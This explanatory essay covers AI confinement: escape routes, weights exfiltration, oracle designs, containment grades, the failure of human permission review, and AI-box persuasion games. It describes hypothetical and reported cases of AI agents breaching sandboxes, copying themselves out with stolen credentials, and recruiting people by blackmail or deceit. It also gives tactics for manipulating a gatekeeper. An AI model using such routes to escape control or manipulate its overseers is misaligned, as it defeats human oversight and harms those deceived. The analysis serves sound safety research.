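# Is letting an AI out of confinement the same as giving it money and physical resources?

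## What it means to confine, release or equip an AI

AI boxing means running an AI system in a computing environment that limits what it can reach and what it can send out. Writers on AI risk have discussed it since at least the early 2000s as a precaution against systems that turn out to have harmful goals, and AI companies now use a less strict version when they test new models. Much of the discussion concerns whether the AI could get out. An AI that did get out would still own nothing at first, and people disagree about how much this matters.

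Suppose a company is testing a language model in a sealed environment, where the model can run programs and one engineer reads its output. Then a mistake in a network setting connects the environment to the internet, and nothing else changes. The model can now read public web pages, write to strangers, sign up for free services, upload files for other people to download, and probe any machine that responds. It still has no money, identity documents, phone number, computer of its own or people working for it. All its computing happens on the company's servers, so the company can stop the model by stopping the servers, if someone notices. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, describes a similar case. A model needed a phone number to open an email account, failed to get the money for one, then found a free email provider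 and continued. The lack of money blocked the first approach but not the second, so the episode doesn't clearly support either side of the dispute.

### The terms

A box, or sandbox, is a computing environment meant to limit what an AI can reach and send. An environment with a flaw that lets the AI get around those limits is still a box. A channel is any route by which information passes between a boxed AI and the outside. The entry on AI boxing at the discussion site LessWrong allows for one channel, limited communication with a human liaison. This liaison, usually called the gatekeeper, has the power to release the AI.

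Channels are easy to overlook. In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote rules for a role-playing game in which one person plays a confined AI and another its gatekeeper. He thought a real AI could obviously exploit some arrangements, including an "input-only" internet connection that can send arbitrary requests for web pages. The address in a request can hold any text the sender chooses, and some servers act on what they receive, so the AI can use the connection to affect the outside world as well as to read. A blueprint that engineers go on to build is also a wide channel.

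An oracle is an AI that affects the world only by answering questions. An agent is an AI that uses tools to complete a task over many steps, such as running programs, filling in forms or sending mail. An oracle can do its job in confinement fairly easily because answering questions needs only a narrow channel, but confinement restricts the actions an agent needs to take to do its job.

Release is the removal or failure of the limits on what an AI can reach. Access is the ability to use an account, system or machine, whoever owns it. Resources are money, computing hardware, goods, and people or machines that do physical work. Much of the argument depends on the difference between access and resources, and a workable test is who can take the thing away and how fast. A model that logs into a company's database with a stolen password has access, which it loses when the company changes the password,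 whereas a model that controls money in an account nobody can freeze has a resource. The border is blurry, since an hour on a stolen cloud account provides real computing while it lasts.

### The grades between a sealed box and lasting control

1. Conversation with one person. Whatever the AI achieves, it achieves through that person.
2. Conversation with many people. It needs only a few who are willing to help, and no single person sees all of what it writes.
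3. Internet access. It can publish, and it can contact machines as well as people.
4. Use of accounts. These may belong to a user or to a stranger, and they bring whatever permissions their owner has.
5. Money. It can pay for what it can't get free.
6. Its own computing hardware. It runs on machines, rented or hijacked, that its developer can't switch off.
7. Physical work. People or robots build, carry and repair things on its instructions.
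8. Lasting control. People can no longer take back what it holds.

The grades are listed in this order for convenience, and an AI can reach them in a different order. A boxed AI with no internet connection and no account still has someone doing physical work for it if an engineer builds whatever it designs. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, describes a hypothetical agent inside a large AI laboratory that gets extra computing power by filing plausible requests for it. The agent then uses compromised credentials to copy itself to outside cloud servers. It acquires money only after that, by reporting software flaws to companies that pay for such reports.

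Lasting control needs a more careful definition because sources use different standards for it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines loss of control as advanced AI systems operating outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate a much stricter standard, under which AI systems could keep growing their own population if every human died. Cotra thinks such systems are nearly imminent, and Lee thinks they may never come. An AI could become impossible to bring back under human control well before it met that standard, while it still depended on power stations run by people.

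An AI might also gain lasting control without being released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions that their own control weakens. Confinement would not prevent this, and it falls mostly outside the dispute about confinement.

### How a release can happen

The simplest way for an AI to leave confinement is for its operator to release it. A company that gives its agent a web browser has released it, in the sense above, and the release of many commercial agents involves nothing more. Testers sometimes do the same. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a model live internet access for a cybersecurity test in 2026, as Anthropic noted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The *Singapore Consensus* lists a deliberate human decision to release a highly autonomous system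 as one way loss of control could begin.

An AI could also persuade someone to release it. Yudkowsky's game tests a narrow version of this, in which the gatekeeper has the full right to decide and must let the AI out voluntarily. It doesn't count if the AI player tricks the gatekeeper into typing the right words, or gets them to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to get loose. Neither restriction holds outside the game. Deceit would work as well as argument, and Yudkowsky remarked that under lax security a real AI could escape by persuading a night janitor who has a cellphone.

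The remaining kind is breach, in which the technical limits fail. OpenAI's models got out this way in 2026, through a previously unknown software flaw. The wrong network setting in the opening case is harder to classify. Nobody decided to connect the model, nobody yielded to its arguments, and it broke nothing to get online. It counts as a breach because the limits failed, but it is evidence more about the people who built the box than about the AI. Vishal Misra, a computing professor, made a similar complaint about the year's incidents more broadly, calling the security of the sandboxes "extremely lax" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*).

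How an AI gets out affects what it has afterward. An operator who chooses to release it usually also gives it accounts, and perhaps a budget. An AI that persuades someone to let it out has at least one person outside who has already helped it. An AI that breaks out has only the credentials it can find, and security staff will search for it as soon as they notice the breach.

### Reaching outside and running elsewhere

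"Out" can mean two things that are easy to confuse: an agent can act beyond the developer's machines, or its weights can be copied from them. A model's weights are the file of learned numbers that makes it up, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model. When an agent breaks into a distant server, its weights ordinarily stay on the developer's machines, and only commands and replies travel. If the developer stops those machines, the agent stops, though programs it planted elsewhere may keep running. But a copy of the model running on someone else's hardware will keep running even if the developer shuts down every server it owns.

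Oliver Sourbut (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*. He separates breaking into other people's systems, breaking out of containment, full escape, and infiltration from the inside, and wrote in October 2026 that only the first two had happened so far. Anthropic likewise reported that its models had not copied themselves out in any of its three incidents.

A rogue deployment is a set of AI agents running without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them. It can run on outside hardware or on the developer's own servers, where the hypothetical agent in *Signals in the Noise* begins.

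Where the weights are stored also matters in judging Anthropic's warnings of 2026. Ortutay reported that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. In October the company warned about AI spread across botnets, networks of hijacked devices, which it said have no central point to shut off. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) also cited an expert who detected "vendor exaggeration". The warning holds in full only if the hijacked devices can run the model or reach copies that are hard to find, since a botnet that takes its instructions from a model on one company's servers does have a central point.

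### The separation view and the sufficiency view

Someone who holds the separation view can concede that confinement can fail and still argue that release gives an AI no resources. The AI would still have to obtain them, and people can stop it from doing so. Nearly everything an AI could use outside confinement belongs to somebody. Banks check identities, cloud companies send bills and close accounts that look stolen, and a person who receives a strange request can refuse it or report it. The AI has to get past obstacles like these repeatedly, and each attempt may leave traces. Most of these obstacles already exist because of human fraudsters and hackers, and they work regardless of how well the AI was confined. Defenders can use AI too. On this view, being clever doesn't in itself give an AI power, because people and institutions grant power and can withhold it.

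The sufficiency view is that contact with people is enough for a capable AI to get released and then obtain resources. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, states this view forcefully. Its page *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* describes an AI that may talk only to a woman called Alice, who is to turn its advice into new technology. In this scenario, Alice has to carry out many steps she doesn't fully understand, because the technology is meant to be something people could not have produced alone. The AI can therefore act in the physical world through her.

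Another page, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, describes how an AI that can reach many people could get help from them by paying, blackmailing or tricking them, or just by asking. Human crime bosses have run their empires from prison using only these methods. When OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT-4o, a model that often flattered its users, many of them demanded it back, even though the model hadn't been trying to recruit anyone.

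This argument is persuasive because it addresses the separation view's list of obstacles. Many people pass all of those checks every day, and an AI that can get some of them to act for it does not need to pass the checks itself. The main question is therefore how reliably an AI can recruit such people, and whether it can keep them working for it once others start to investigate.

The sufficiency view combines two claims, that talk is enough to get an AI out of confinement and that being out is enough for it to get money and physical resources. Either can be true without the other. If an AI can talk its way out but can't obtain resources outside, it will be online without money until somebody shuts it down. If gatekeepers never give in but an AI at large can readily earn or steal what it needs, persuasion will fail, but a single breach, or a single operator's decision to release the AI, will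 still lead to it getting those resources.

Evidence that an AI could get out of confinement is therefore not direct evidence that it could get money and physical resources, or vice versa. Yudkowsky's games, some of which he won, bear only on getting out, because they stop when the gatekeeper gives in and the rules forbid the AI player to offer real money. A model's failure to pay for a phone number bears only on getting money and resources. An AI that could persuade a gatekeeper who had resolved to refuse could presumably also persuade strangers who had made no such resolution. But success with strangers wouldn't show that it could persuade a gatekeeper, because an AI on the internet can write to thousands of people and needs only a few of them to agree, while a gatekeeper is one person who knows what to expect.

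Alice doesn't fit either claim neatly, because she does physical work for an AI that never leaves its box. If the argument about her is right, an AI can gain resources before it gets out, and it may not need to get out at all.

### From sealed hardware to browser agents

The early debate focused on persuasion because talking to people was the imagined AI's only way out. Yudkowsky's account of the games begins with a dialogue in which one speaker proposes keeping an AI in sealed hardware, able to communicate only with its original programmers, until they are convinced that it is safe. The other replies that an AI beyond human intelligence would simply convince them to let it out, and that "Humans are not secure."

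According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sceptics around 2010 still objected that nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom of action. Developers have since given AI that freedom by letting models run code and browse the web, and by selling products that read a customer's email. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 agent products and sorts them into chat, enterprise and browser agents. Browser agents need internet access to work.

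Companies still put unreleased models into sandboxes for hacking tests, often with the usual safeguards switched off. But the claim that an AI could talk its way out of confinement matters little for agents already on sale, because the operator released them before their first conversation. These agents start with internet access and often with the use of a customer's accounts. The open question is how much more they could gain access to.

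## What confinement costs in usefulness

Most operators don't keep their AIs in sealed boxes, because a sealed AI earns them nothing. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the extreme case, in which developers bury the computers in a dozen metres of concrete and let nobody near them. Such an AI would be safe, but nobody would receive its answers. A useful box therefore needs at least one channel to the outside, and its designers have to decide how much to let through.

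### Why a leakproof box would be pointless

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) suggested that developers create the first AIs of human level and above in virtual worlds simulated on a computer. An AI could do as it liked there without being able to act on our world, and people could study it under many conditions before deciding whether to give it access to anything real. In the ideal version, which he called leakproof, no action inside the simulation could lead out of it.

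Chalmers then argued that this ideal is "impossible, or at least pointless". An AI that is useful, or even interesting, has to affect people somehow, and at a minimum they have to be able to observe it. Once they do, information has left the simulation and begun to affect the same people who control whether the AI gets out. Chalmers expected the creators to keep some way of giving the AI access to the internet or physical machinery, since many of the benefits of a very intelligent AI might depend on it.

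Information can leak inward too. An AI that had read human writing could model how its observers think, and a superintelligent one could use this to get them to let it out, even if it never spoke to them directly. Chalmers concluded that designers would also have to keep information about people away from the AI, including clues in the design of its world. Today that would greatly limit AI's usefulness, because developers make language models by training them on human writing.

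Observing an AI lets information out, almost by definition. Chalmers predicted that a superintelligence could use this to get itself released, based on what it would presumably understand about psychology. He was more hopeful about weaker systems. He thought a virtual world was almost certainly safer than a robot body and would probably let people watch the AI for an initial period without giving it any control. The main drawback he saw was computational. The AI could run no faster than the machine hosting its world, and simulating a detailed world would use much of that machine's capacity.

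### Two designs for an oracle

An oracle, an AI that only answers questions, is a compromise between a sealed box and open access. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined the idea after more general approaches to making superintelligent AI safe had turned out harder than expected, and found that even an AI this limited presents considerable challenges. People act on the answers, so an oracle with its own aims could choose an answer for its effect on the reader.

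*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes two oracle designs meant to be safe even on very pessimistic assumptions. The paper assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that escaping would bring it the highest reward it can get, and that at least one of its possible outputs would eventually lead to escape. Under these assumptions, an ordinary oracle will give such an output. The low-bandwidth oracle can't give one, and the counterfactual oracle gains nothing by doing so.

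The low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list of answers that people have drawn up so that none could lead to its release. The strictest version allows only "yes" and "no". A longer list might contain the companies on a stock exchange, with the operators asking which stock will do best over the next week. At the end of the week, the operators rank the stocks by performance. If there are n companies and the oracle's choice ranks r-th, its reward is (n − r)/(n − 1), which is 1 for the best stock and 0 for the worst.

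This design can handle questions with no obvious right answer. Suppose the list contains research projects that need funding. The operators can fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. Their judgement of "better" can be entirely subjective.

An oracle that can only choose answers from a list works badly when giving an answer can make it true. If the oracle names a stock and investors rush to buy it, the oracle has determined the outcome, which it may have preferred for other reasons. The oracle also can't propose anything that isn't on the list, so it can say which of a thousand known compounds to test first but can't suggest a new one. Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider permitting every message below a certain length, which would allow more general answers. Safety would then depend on someone's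 estimate of how long a message has to be to do harm.

The counterfactual oracle can write answers of any length. With some small probability, the system hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic process later checks it against what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, the system gives the oracle a reward of zero and shuts it down, and people read the answer only afterwards. The oracle can therefore earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers.

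H is the event that the oracle's prediction stays hidden, F is the quantity it predicts, and o is the prediction. The reward is I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if H happens and 0 if it doesn't, and S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)². Under this rule, an oracle gets the best average score by predicting the expected value of F. Since the reward is zero unless H happens, its best prediction is the expected value of F given H, meaning given that nobody ever sees the prediction.

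This method suits forecasts of things an automatic process can measure later, such as a share price in three months' time, and operators can ask for many forecasts at once. But a question about whether a medical treatment works will get a useful answer only if somebody still tests the treatment whenever the system hides the answer. The method suits inventions even less, because nobody can build and test a hidden design.

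The forecasts also describe what would happen if nobody read them, which differs slightly from what happens when someone does. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this with a small neural network that learned to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would otherwise have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the published prediction was 6. The network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its published predictions stayed wrong because actual profits were 30% higher. This doesn't matter for some purposes, such as finding out how bad a flood will be if nobody prepares.

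Operators would also need the discipline not to put the same question to a second oracle after the system hides an answer. The first oracle could foresee a second attempt, and its prediction would then be about a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. People who wanted an answer badly enough to build an oracle would be tempted to ask again after getting a blank.

### How much an answer can carry

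A choice among k answers carries at most log2(k) bits of information. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, a choice from 32 answers five, and a choice from 1,000 about 10. A hundred answers, each chosen from a list of 1,000, carry at most about 1,000 bits in total. At eight bits a character, that is 125 characters of ordinary text, or roughly one sentence. A 300-word chatbot reply comes to about 14,000 bits by the same count, so a company that sells conversation has already given up the protection that comes from tightly limiting how much information an AI can send.

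Ten bits can still identify the most promising of a thousand drug candidates, which might save a laboratory years, but they are too few to convey a computer program, a proof or a blueprint. To get from 10 bits to 20, the designers have to expand the list of possible answers from a thousand entries to a million, and they have to be confident that every entry is safe.

Asking more questions gets more information out of an oracle, but answers that are safe separately may not be safe together. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of operators who trust messages of up to 5 bits but want a 10-bit answer. They might ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. Each half would come from a list of 32 safe messages, but nobody would have checked the 1,024 combinations. In their analysis, splitting the question is acceptable only if the operators can verify and reward the first half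 before they ask for the second. An oracle should also care only about the reward for its current answer, because if it cared about later rewards, it could build up a harmful message over many harmless-looking replies.

The number of bits limits how complicated a message can be, but does little to limit how much it matters. If the operators ask whether the AI is safe to release, the answer takes one bit, so they have to check the question as well as the list.

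### Light, medium and heavy containment

Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, sorted boxes partly by what researchers would put up with. Their three grades look like this:

| Grade | Examples | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Firewalls, software sandboxes, virtual machines (simulated computers that run on real ones) | Small, with simple setup and little inconvenience in use |
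| Medium | Stopping the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs; a second, independent system of live supervision; specialised hardware | Modest, with total costs staying within the same order of magnitude |
| Heavy | A few yes-or-no answers, shuffled before anyone sees them; running the AI entirely on encrypted data; a data centre in a very inaccessible place | Very high, in both computing speed and what the AI can do |

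An oracle that answers only yes or no counts as heavy containment. Babcock and colleagues expected competition to rule out heavy containment, because any team that used it would fall behind. Researchers who thought they might be close to human-level AI would probably accept medium containment. Those who expected a smaller advance would accept only light containment, and only if it was convenient.

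A very strict box can be less secure than a moderate one that people leave switched on. The guidelines warn of a system that is "secure but unusable", or one that researchers can use only up to a point, after which somebody disables an important protection to get the work done.

Babcock and colleagues didn't expect light containment to hold a superintelligence. Every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they looked at had a critical flaw that was discovered within the previous two years. They also noticed that containment can hinder safety research. Withholding information about people should make an AI worse at manipulating them, but the AI needs the same kind of information to learn human values.

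### A theorem about all possible programs

Some writers have argued that no box can be guaranteed to work, however much its builders are willing to give up. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) bases its version of this argument on the halting problem. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

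The proof starts with the assumption that there is a perfect harm checker, which can determine whether running any given program will harm people. For any program T, we can build a larger program that runs T and then does something harmful if T stops. The larger program harms people if and only if T stops, so we could find out whether T stops by applying the harm checker to the larger program. Turing and Church showed that no method can do this for every T, so the perfect harm checker can't exist.

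The proof's scope depends on what "contain" means. Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm, and allows it to act otherwise. A control that blocks everything fails the second condition, but it never lets any harm through and doesn't have to predict anything, so the proof doesn't rule it out. The proof also doesn't rule out a cautious checker that approves only what it can show to be harmless and blocks the rest. Such a checker would block a good deal of harmless work, so the theorem amounts to a precise version of the trade-off between safety and usefulness.

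The theorem also covers every possible program at once, so little follows from it about any particular system. No procedure solves the halting problem in general, but it's easy to see that a program that prints one word and ends will stop, and engineers prove much harder things about real software. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification, which means proving that a program behaves as intended, works for restricted kinds of program such as train scheduling. They reply that a superintelligence couldn't be restricted in this way, because people would want it to work on epidemics, poverty and climate change, with powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. They may be right, but the theorem doesn't show that people would want this.

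Confining an AI also doesn't require predicting what it will do. If the only way out is a small device that passes on one of 32 listed answers, each answer carries at most five bits, whatever program produced it. Engineers would have to verify the device, but that is far easier than verifying the AI. The proof itself relies on this kind of isolation, since it assumes that running T does no harm in itself because T can't reach the outside world. Alfonseca and colleagues have shown that no perfect general method exists for deciding when to lift isolation, not that isolation fails. The same limit applies to phone apps, which people install every day without such a method.

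The more recent *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) also finds a conflict between being helpful and being harmless. Its theorem covers advice that both an attacker and a defender can read, so it concerns the misuse of answers and has no direct bearing on confinement.

### Why operators open the box

Even a strict box that works is only useful if people are willing to use it. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that people who use agents will outcompete people who use AIs only as tools. Agents are worth more economically because they can act. Gwern also expected them to become more intelligent, partly because an agent can decide how best to acquire new data. On this argument, a company that sold only oracles would have a product that did less and improved more slowly.

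In simulations of 2025 to 2045 by the research organisation RAND, an economy that embraced agents grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster than one that limited AI to assisting people. The model assumes that developers have solved the safety problems, so it estimates the incentive to embrace agents without accounting for what might go wrong.

Anthropic reports in *How we contain Claude across products* that the same pressure changed its own practice. In 2025, the company would have refused to give its model Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By May 2026 this level of access was routine, and Anthropic says its developers were more productive as a result. The company reasoned that as agents become able to do the work of a person or a team, it gives up more by not using them. But it sometimes decides the other way, as in April 2026, when it held back Claude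 Mythos Preview because it judged that the model could do too much damage.

Two of Anthropic's products show how confinement limits what an AI can do. When Claude runs code for a claude.ai user, it works in a container on a server, and the container disappears when the session ends. Claude can do very little damage there, but it also can't keep a lasting workspace or open the files on the user's computer. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, runs on the user's own machine, with access to files, the command line and the network. Anthropic thinks a coding agent has limited usefulness without this access.

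Customers who install Claude Code release an agent and give it access in a single step, without the agent having to escape. The separation view treats release and access as two steps, but these customers release the agent so that it can use their files and accounts. Some agents now also get a means of payment.

The customer can still withdraw the access, so this doesn't refute the separation view. But unlike an escaped AI, an agent released this way doesn't have to search for its first accounts.

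### How closely people supervise their agents

A customer can give an agent access and still insist on approving each use of it. Claude Code originally worked this way, asking the user before it changed a file or ran a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that this meant nobody could start a large task "and walk away". An Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions found that users average 20 hours a week with Claude Code, and that the estimated value of a typical task rose by about 25% in the seven months to April 2026.

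Users approve almost every permission request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. These rates don't show much by themselves, because most requests are for routine commands that a careful person would approve. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they are evidently willing to refuse when they read closely.

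To test whether people were reading the permission requests, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automatic checker, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

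Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was about to make auto mode the default, and the testers may have been careless because the code wasn't theirs, but neither would easily explain the drop. The separation view relies partly on people refusing strange requests, and these testers refused only a small share of the dangerous commands. The commands came from a tool they were using for work, among dozens of harmless requests, so the result may not carry over to a strange message from an unknown sender.

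Many users turn off permission requests. According to the August figures, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share had passed 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for newer users. Some users had apparently stopped approving every step and begun watching for trouble instead, which works only if they notice it.

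Most of these stretches are short. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and hardly changed over the months of the study, but the longest one turn in a thousand went from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic also estimated that, across the wider range of agents other companies build on its models, 73% of actions had a person involved in some way and 0.8% were irreversible. These estimates are rough because Claude did the classifying and Anthropic couldn't see how its customers' systems worked as a whole. All the figures come from one company, and mostly from programmers.

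Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have run in auto mode by default, and in October the company announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. Among business customers, people who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). Some of that gap may exist because keener users adopted auto mode first.

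### When a box makes an agent more useful

For some work, though, a good sandbox makes an agent more useful, because the user doesn't have to approve each step if the agent can't reach anything important. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox for Claude Code, released in October 2025, that lets the agent change files only in the folder it is working on and connect only to approved servers. Within those limits, the agent runs commands without asking. In Anthropic's internal use, this cut permission requests by 84%.

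The makers of the coding tool Cursor had a similar experience. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland report in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and that a third of requests on supported systems were running in the sandbox. This took some work, because many ordinary commands for building or testing software need unexpected permissions, and a crude sandbox would have blocked them and broken the agent's work. Agents also tended to keep repeating a blocked command. They did much better once the sandbox told them which limit they had hit and when to ask the user for more permissions.

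These results undercut the strongest form of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that letting an AI affect the world enough to be useful means losing the safety of confinement. A programmer can get working code from a sandboxed agent that hasn't touched the rest of the computer. But Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about a superintelligence whose work nobody can check. The programmer can read and test the code before using it, and Alice, in their example, can't do the equivalent. Commercial sandboxes are also mostly light containment by the 2017 standard, and Babcock and colleagues didn't expect light containment to hold anything that capable.

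A sandboxed agent is more useful than one that asks permission at every step, but not more useful than an agent with unlimited access that happens to make no mistakes. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. When the company put its office assistant, Claude Cowork, entirely inside a virtual machine, customers' security software could no longer monitor it. The whole product also became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the part that directs the agent outside and ran only code inside. The company judged that this weakened security only slightly.

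How much a sandbox can help depends on whether the agent can do its work inside it. An agent repairing a program can do most of the job in one folder with the network switched off. When Cursor's sandboxed agents do stop to ask for something, it is most often internet access. An agent that answers customers' email or orders supplies would need that access from the start.

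## Whether conversation alone can get an AI released

A confined AI is useful only if at least one person can read its output. Yudkowsky argued in 2002 that this person is the weak point in the confinement. Engineers can make the hardware more secure, but someone must still be able to decide that the AI is safe and let it out. An AI that thinks faster and better than people could influence that person's decision through text alone.

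A gatekeeper's resolution to refuse only works for as long as he wants to keep it, and an AI might be able to change what he wants by talking to him. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, a sceptic says that he can always say no, and that he can't imagine any words that would change his mind. He is told that the AI wouldn't need to overcome his wishes: "It would make you want to let it out." Being unable to imagine a winning argument isn't much protection if the AI is better than the gatekeeper at finding arguments.

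How much this matters depends on how persuasive an AI can be, and nobody can work that out by reasoning alone. Yudkowsky used a game to test it.

### The AI-box games

The two players talk in a private text channel for at least two hours. The AI player may lie, flatter and threaten within the story, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including ignoring logic and dropping out of character, but must keep talking. The only real stake is a small sum the AI player pays after failing, $10 in the first game and $20 in the second.

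Several rules help the AI player more than they seem to. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and both must treat the cure as real. If the gatekeeper tests it, the AI player decides what the tests show. A gatekeeper who wants a week to think doesn't get one, because the AI player can announce that the week has passed. The gatekeeper also can't consult a friend or insist on a committee. A real gatekeeper could do all of these things, and a sensible one probably would.

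Neither player may reveal anything but the result unless both agree. Yudkowsky wanted to stop onlookers from reading a transcript and deciding that they would have held out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, playing the AI, won the first two AI-box games, against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean that July. According to *AI-Box Experiment*, a web page on the history of the games, people then offered him up to $5,000 if he could persuade them to let him out. He played three more games, won one and lost two, and gave up in 2005 because he disliked who he became when he was losing. The LessWrong entry on AI boxing says Justin Corwin played 26 games with no time limit and won many but not all of them.

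A player called Tuxedage lost as the AI in January 2013 but later beat a gatekeeper called SoundLogic. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage describes that game and gives advice for both sides, recommending that the AI player write a script beforehand, set a pace that leaves the gatekeeper no time to think, and rely on emotional trickery. Even so, Tuxedage thought the gatekeeper should win by default, and lost two more games in September 2013.

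SoundLogic had agreed to play partly out of curiosity, unable to imagine what sort of argument might work. When a reader later asked whether letting the AI out still seemed right, SoundLogic said no and described the experience as something like a phase. Such a change of mind would not help with a real AI, because the gatekeeper only has to be willing for as long as it takes to open the box.

Datawitch, the gatekeeper in another game, was sure of winning but gave in after about four hours. Datawitch describes the conversation as exhausting in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. The AI player was a housemate who knew Datawitch well, and no money was at stake.

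### What the games can establish

Yudkowsky calls the results of his AI-box experiments "strictly anecdotal evidence". He set out to test the claim that no determined person could ever be talked into releasing an AI, and one honest loss by a gatekeeper is enough to refute it. Estimating how often real gatekeepers would give in takes far more evidence.

Nobody knows how many games people have played. A gatekeeper who wins after two dull hours has little reason to write about it, and one reader of Datawitch's account admitted winning without reporting it. Tuxedage believed only two people had ever won as the AI, but that doesn't fit Corwin's record.

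The players also chose to take part. Yudkowsky would only play people who recommended boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, which should have made them harder to beat than most. But they were also willing to spend an evening taking a strange hypothetical argument seriously, and someone who found the game silly might have been harder still to beat. Corwin approached his own subjects, so his players were at least selected differently.

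The most serious problem is that the gatekeeper knows that releasing the AI will have no real consequences. They might give in because they are tired or want to help convince the public that AI is dangerous, and the secrecy rule means nobody can check. Another of Datawitch's readers offered to play as gatekeeper at odds of ten to one, risking up to $100,000, and predicted that nobody would accept. Yudkowsky lost two of the three games he played after people began offering large sums. These losses are consistent with higher stakes making gatekeepers firmer, but three games are very little evidence. The people who offered the money may also have been the most stubborn.

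Defenders of the games reply that a human player is a weak stand-in for a superhuman AI. Datawitch points out that a real AI would know more, think faster and have far more than four hours, perhaps a full working day, every day. It could also use tricks that the rules forbid. If ordinary people sometimes win despite these handicaps, a much more capable AI should win more often.

That seems right about the direction, but it doesn't establish how much more often. The more intelligent party doesn't always win an argument. One of Tuxedage's readers gave the example of getting a two-year-old who hates you to eat vegetables. The child is far less intelligent than the adult but can still refuse.

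### How persuasive AI has been in experiments

Controlled experiments measure something narrower than the games do, usually how far a short conversation moves people's opinions, but they have thousands of participants and proper comparison groups. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI with skilled people, covering four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

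In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved people on average, compared with the control group, and how many points further the AI moved them.

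| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was above the AI's average.

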